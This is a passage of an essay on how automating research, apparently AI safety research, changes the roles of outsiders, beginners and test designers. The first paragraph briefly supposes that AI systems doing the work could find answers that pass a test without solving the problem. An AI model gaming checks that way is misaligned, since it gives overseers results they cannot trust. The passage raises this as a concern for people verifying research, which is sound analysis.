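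Specifying a problem means turning a vague worry into a question whose answer would matter, which is hard when people disagree about what the worry is. Checking answers also becomes harder if the systems doing the work can find ones that pass a test without solving the problem. The elegant genetic code proposed in 1957 met its authors' criterion perfectly but was wrong, and an automated researcher could produce many answers like it. Someone would also have to judge whether a result from today's AI systems will hold for more capable ones.

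Automation could reduce the value of outsiders where their advantage has been clearest, on well-specified problems that incumbents can't solve. Language models are trained on textbooks in physics, chemistry and neuroscience, so incumbents may be able to borrow a method from another field by asking a model. They would still need to recognise when the method doesn't fit the problem, and an outsider who has used it for years is likely to be better at that.

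An outsider trained in an exacting science might become more useful for designing tests than for solving problems. In the model of false paradigms, a more powerful test could allow a better theory to win when it had been losing. People from any field who have spent their careers finding out how experiments go wrong would be useful here, if they learn enough about AI systems to know what could go wrong with them.

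Beginners could lose the most, because they have usually learned research and shown their ability by solving small problems that a mentor has specified. If AI systems solve those problems, mentors have less reason to give them to beginners. The field might then have to pay people to solve these problems anyway, so that some of them eventually learn to pose better ones.
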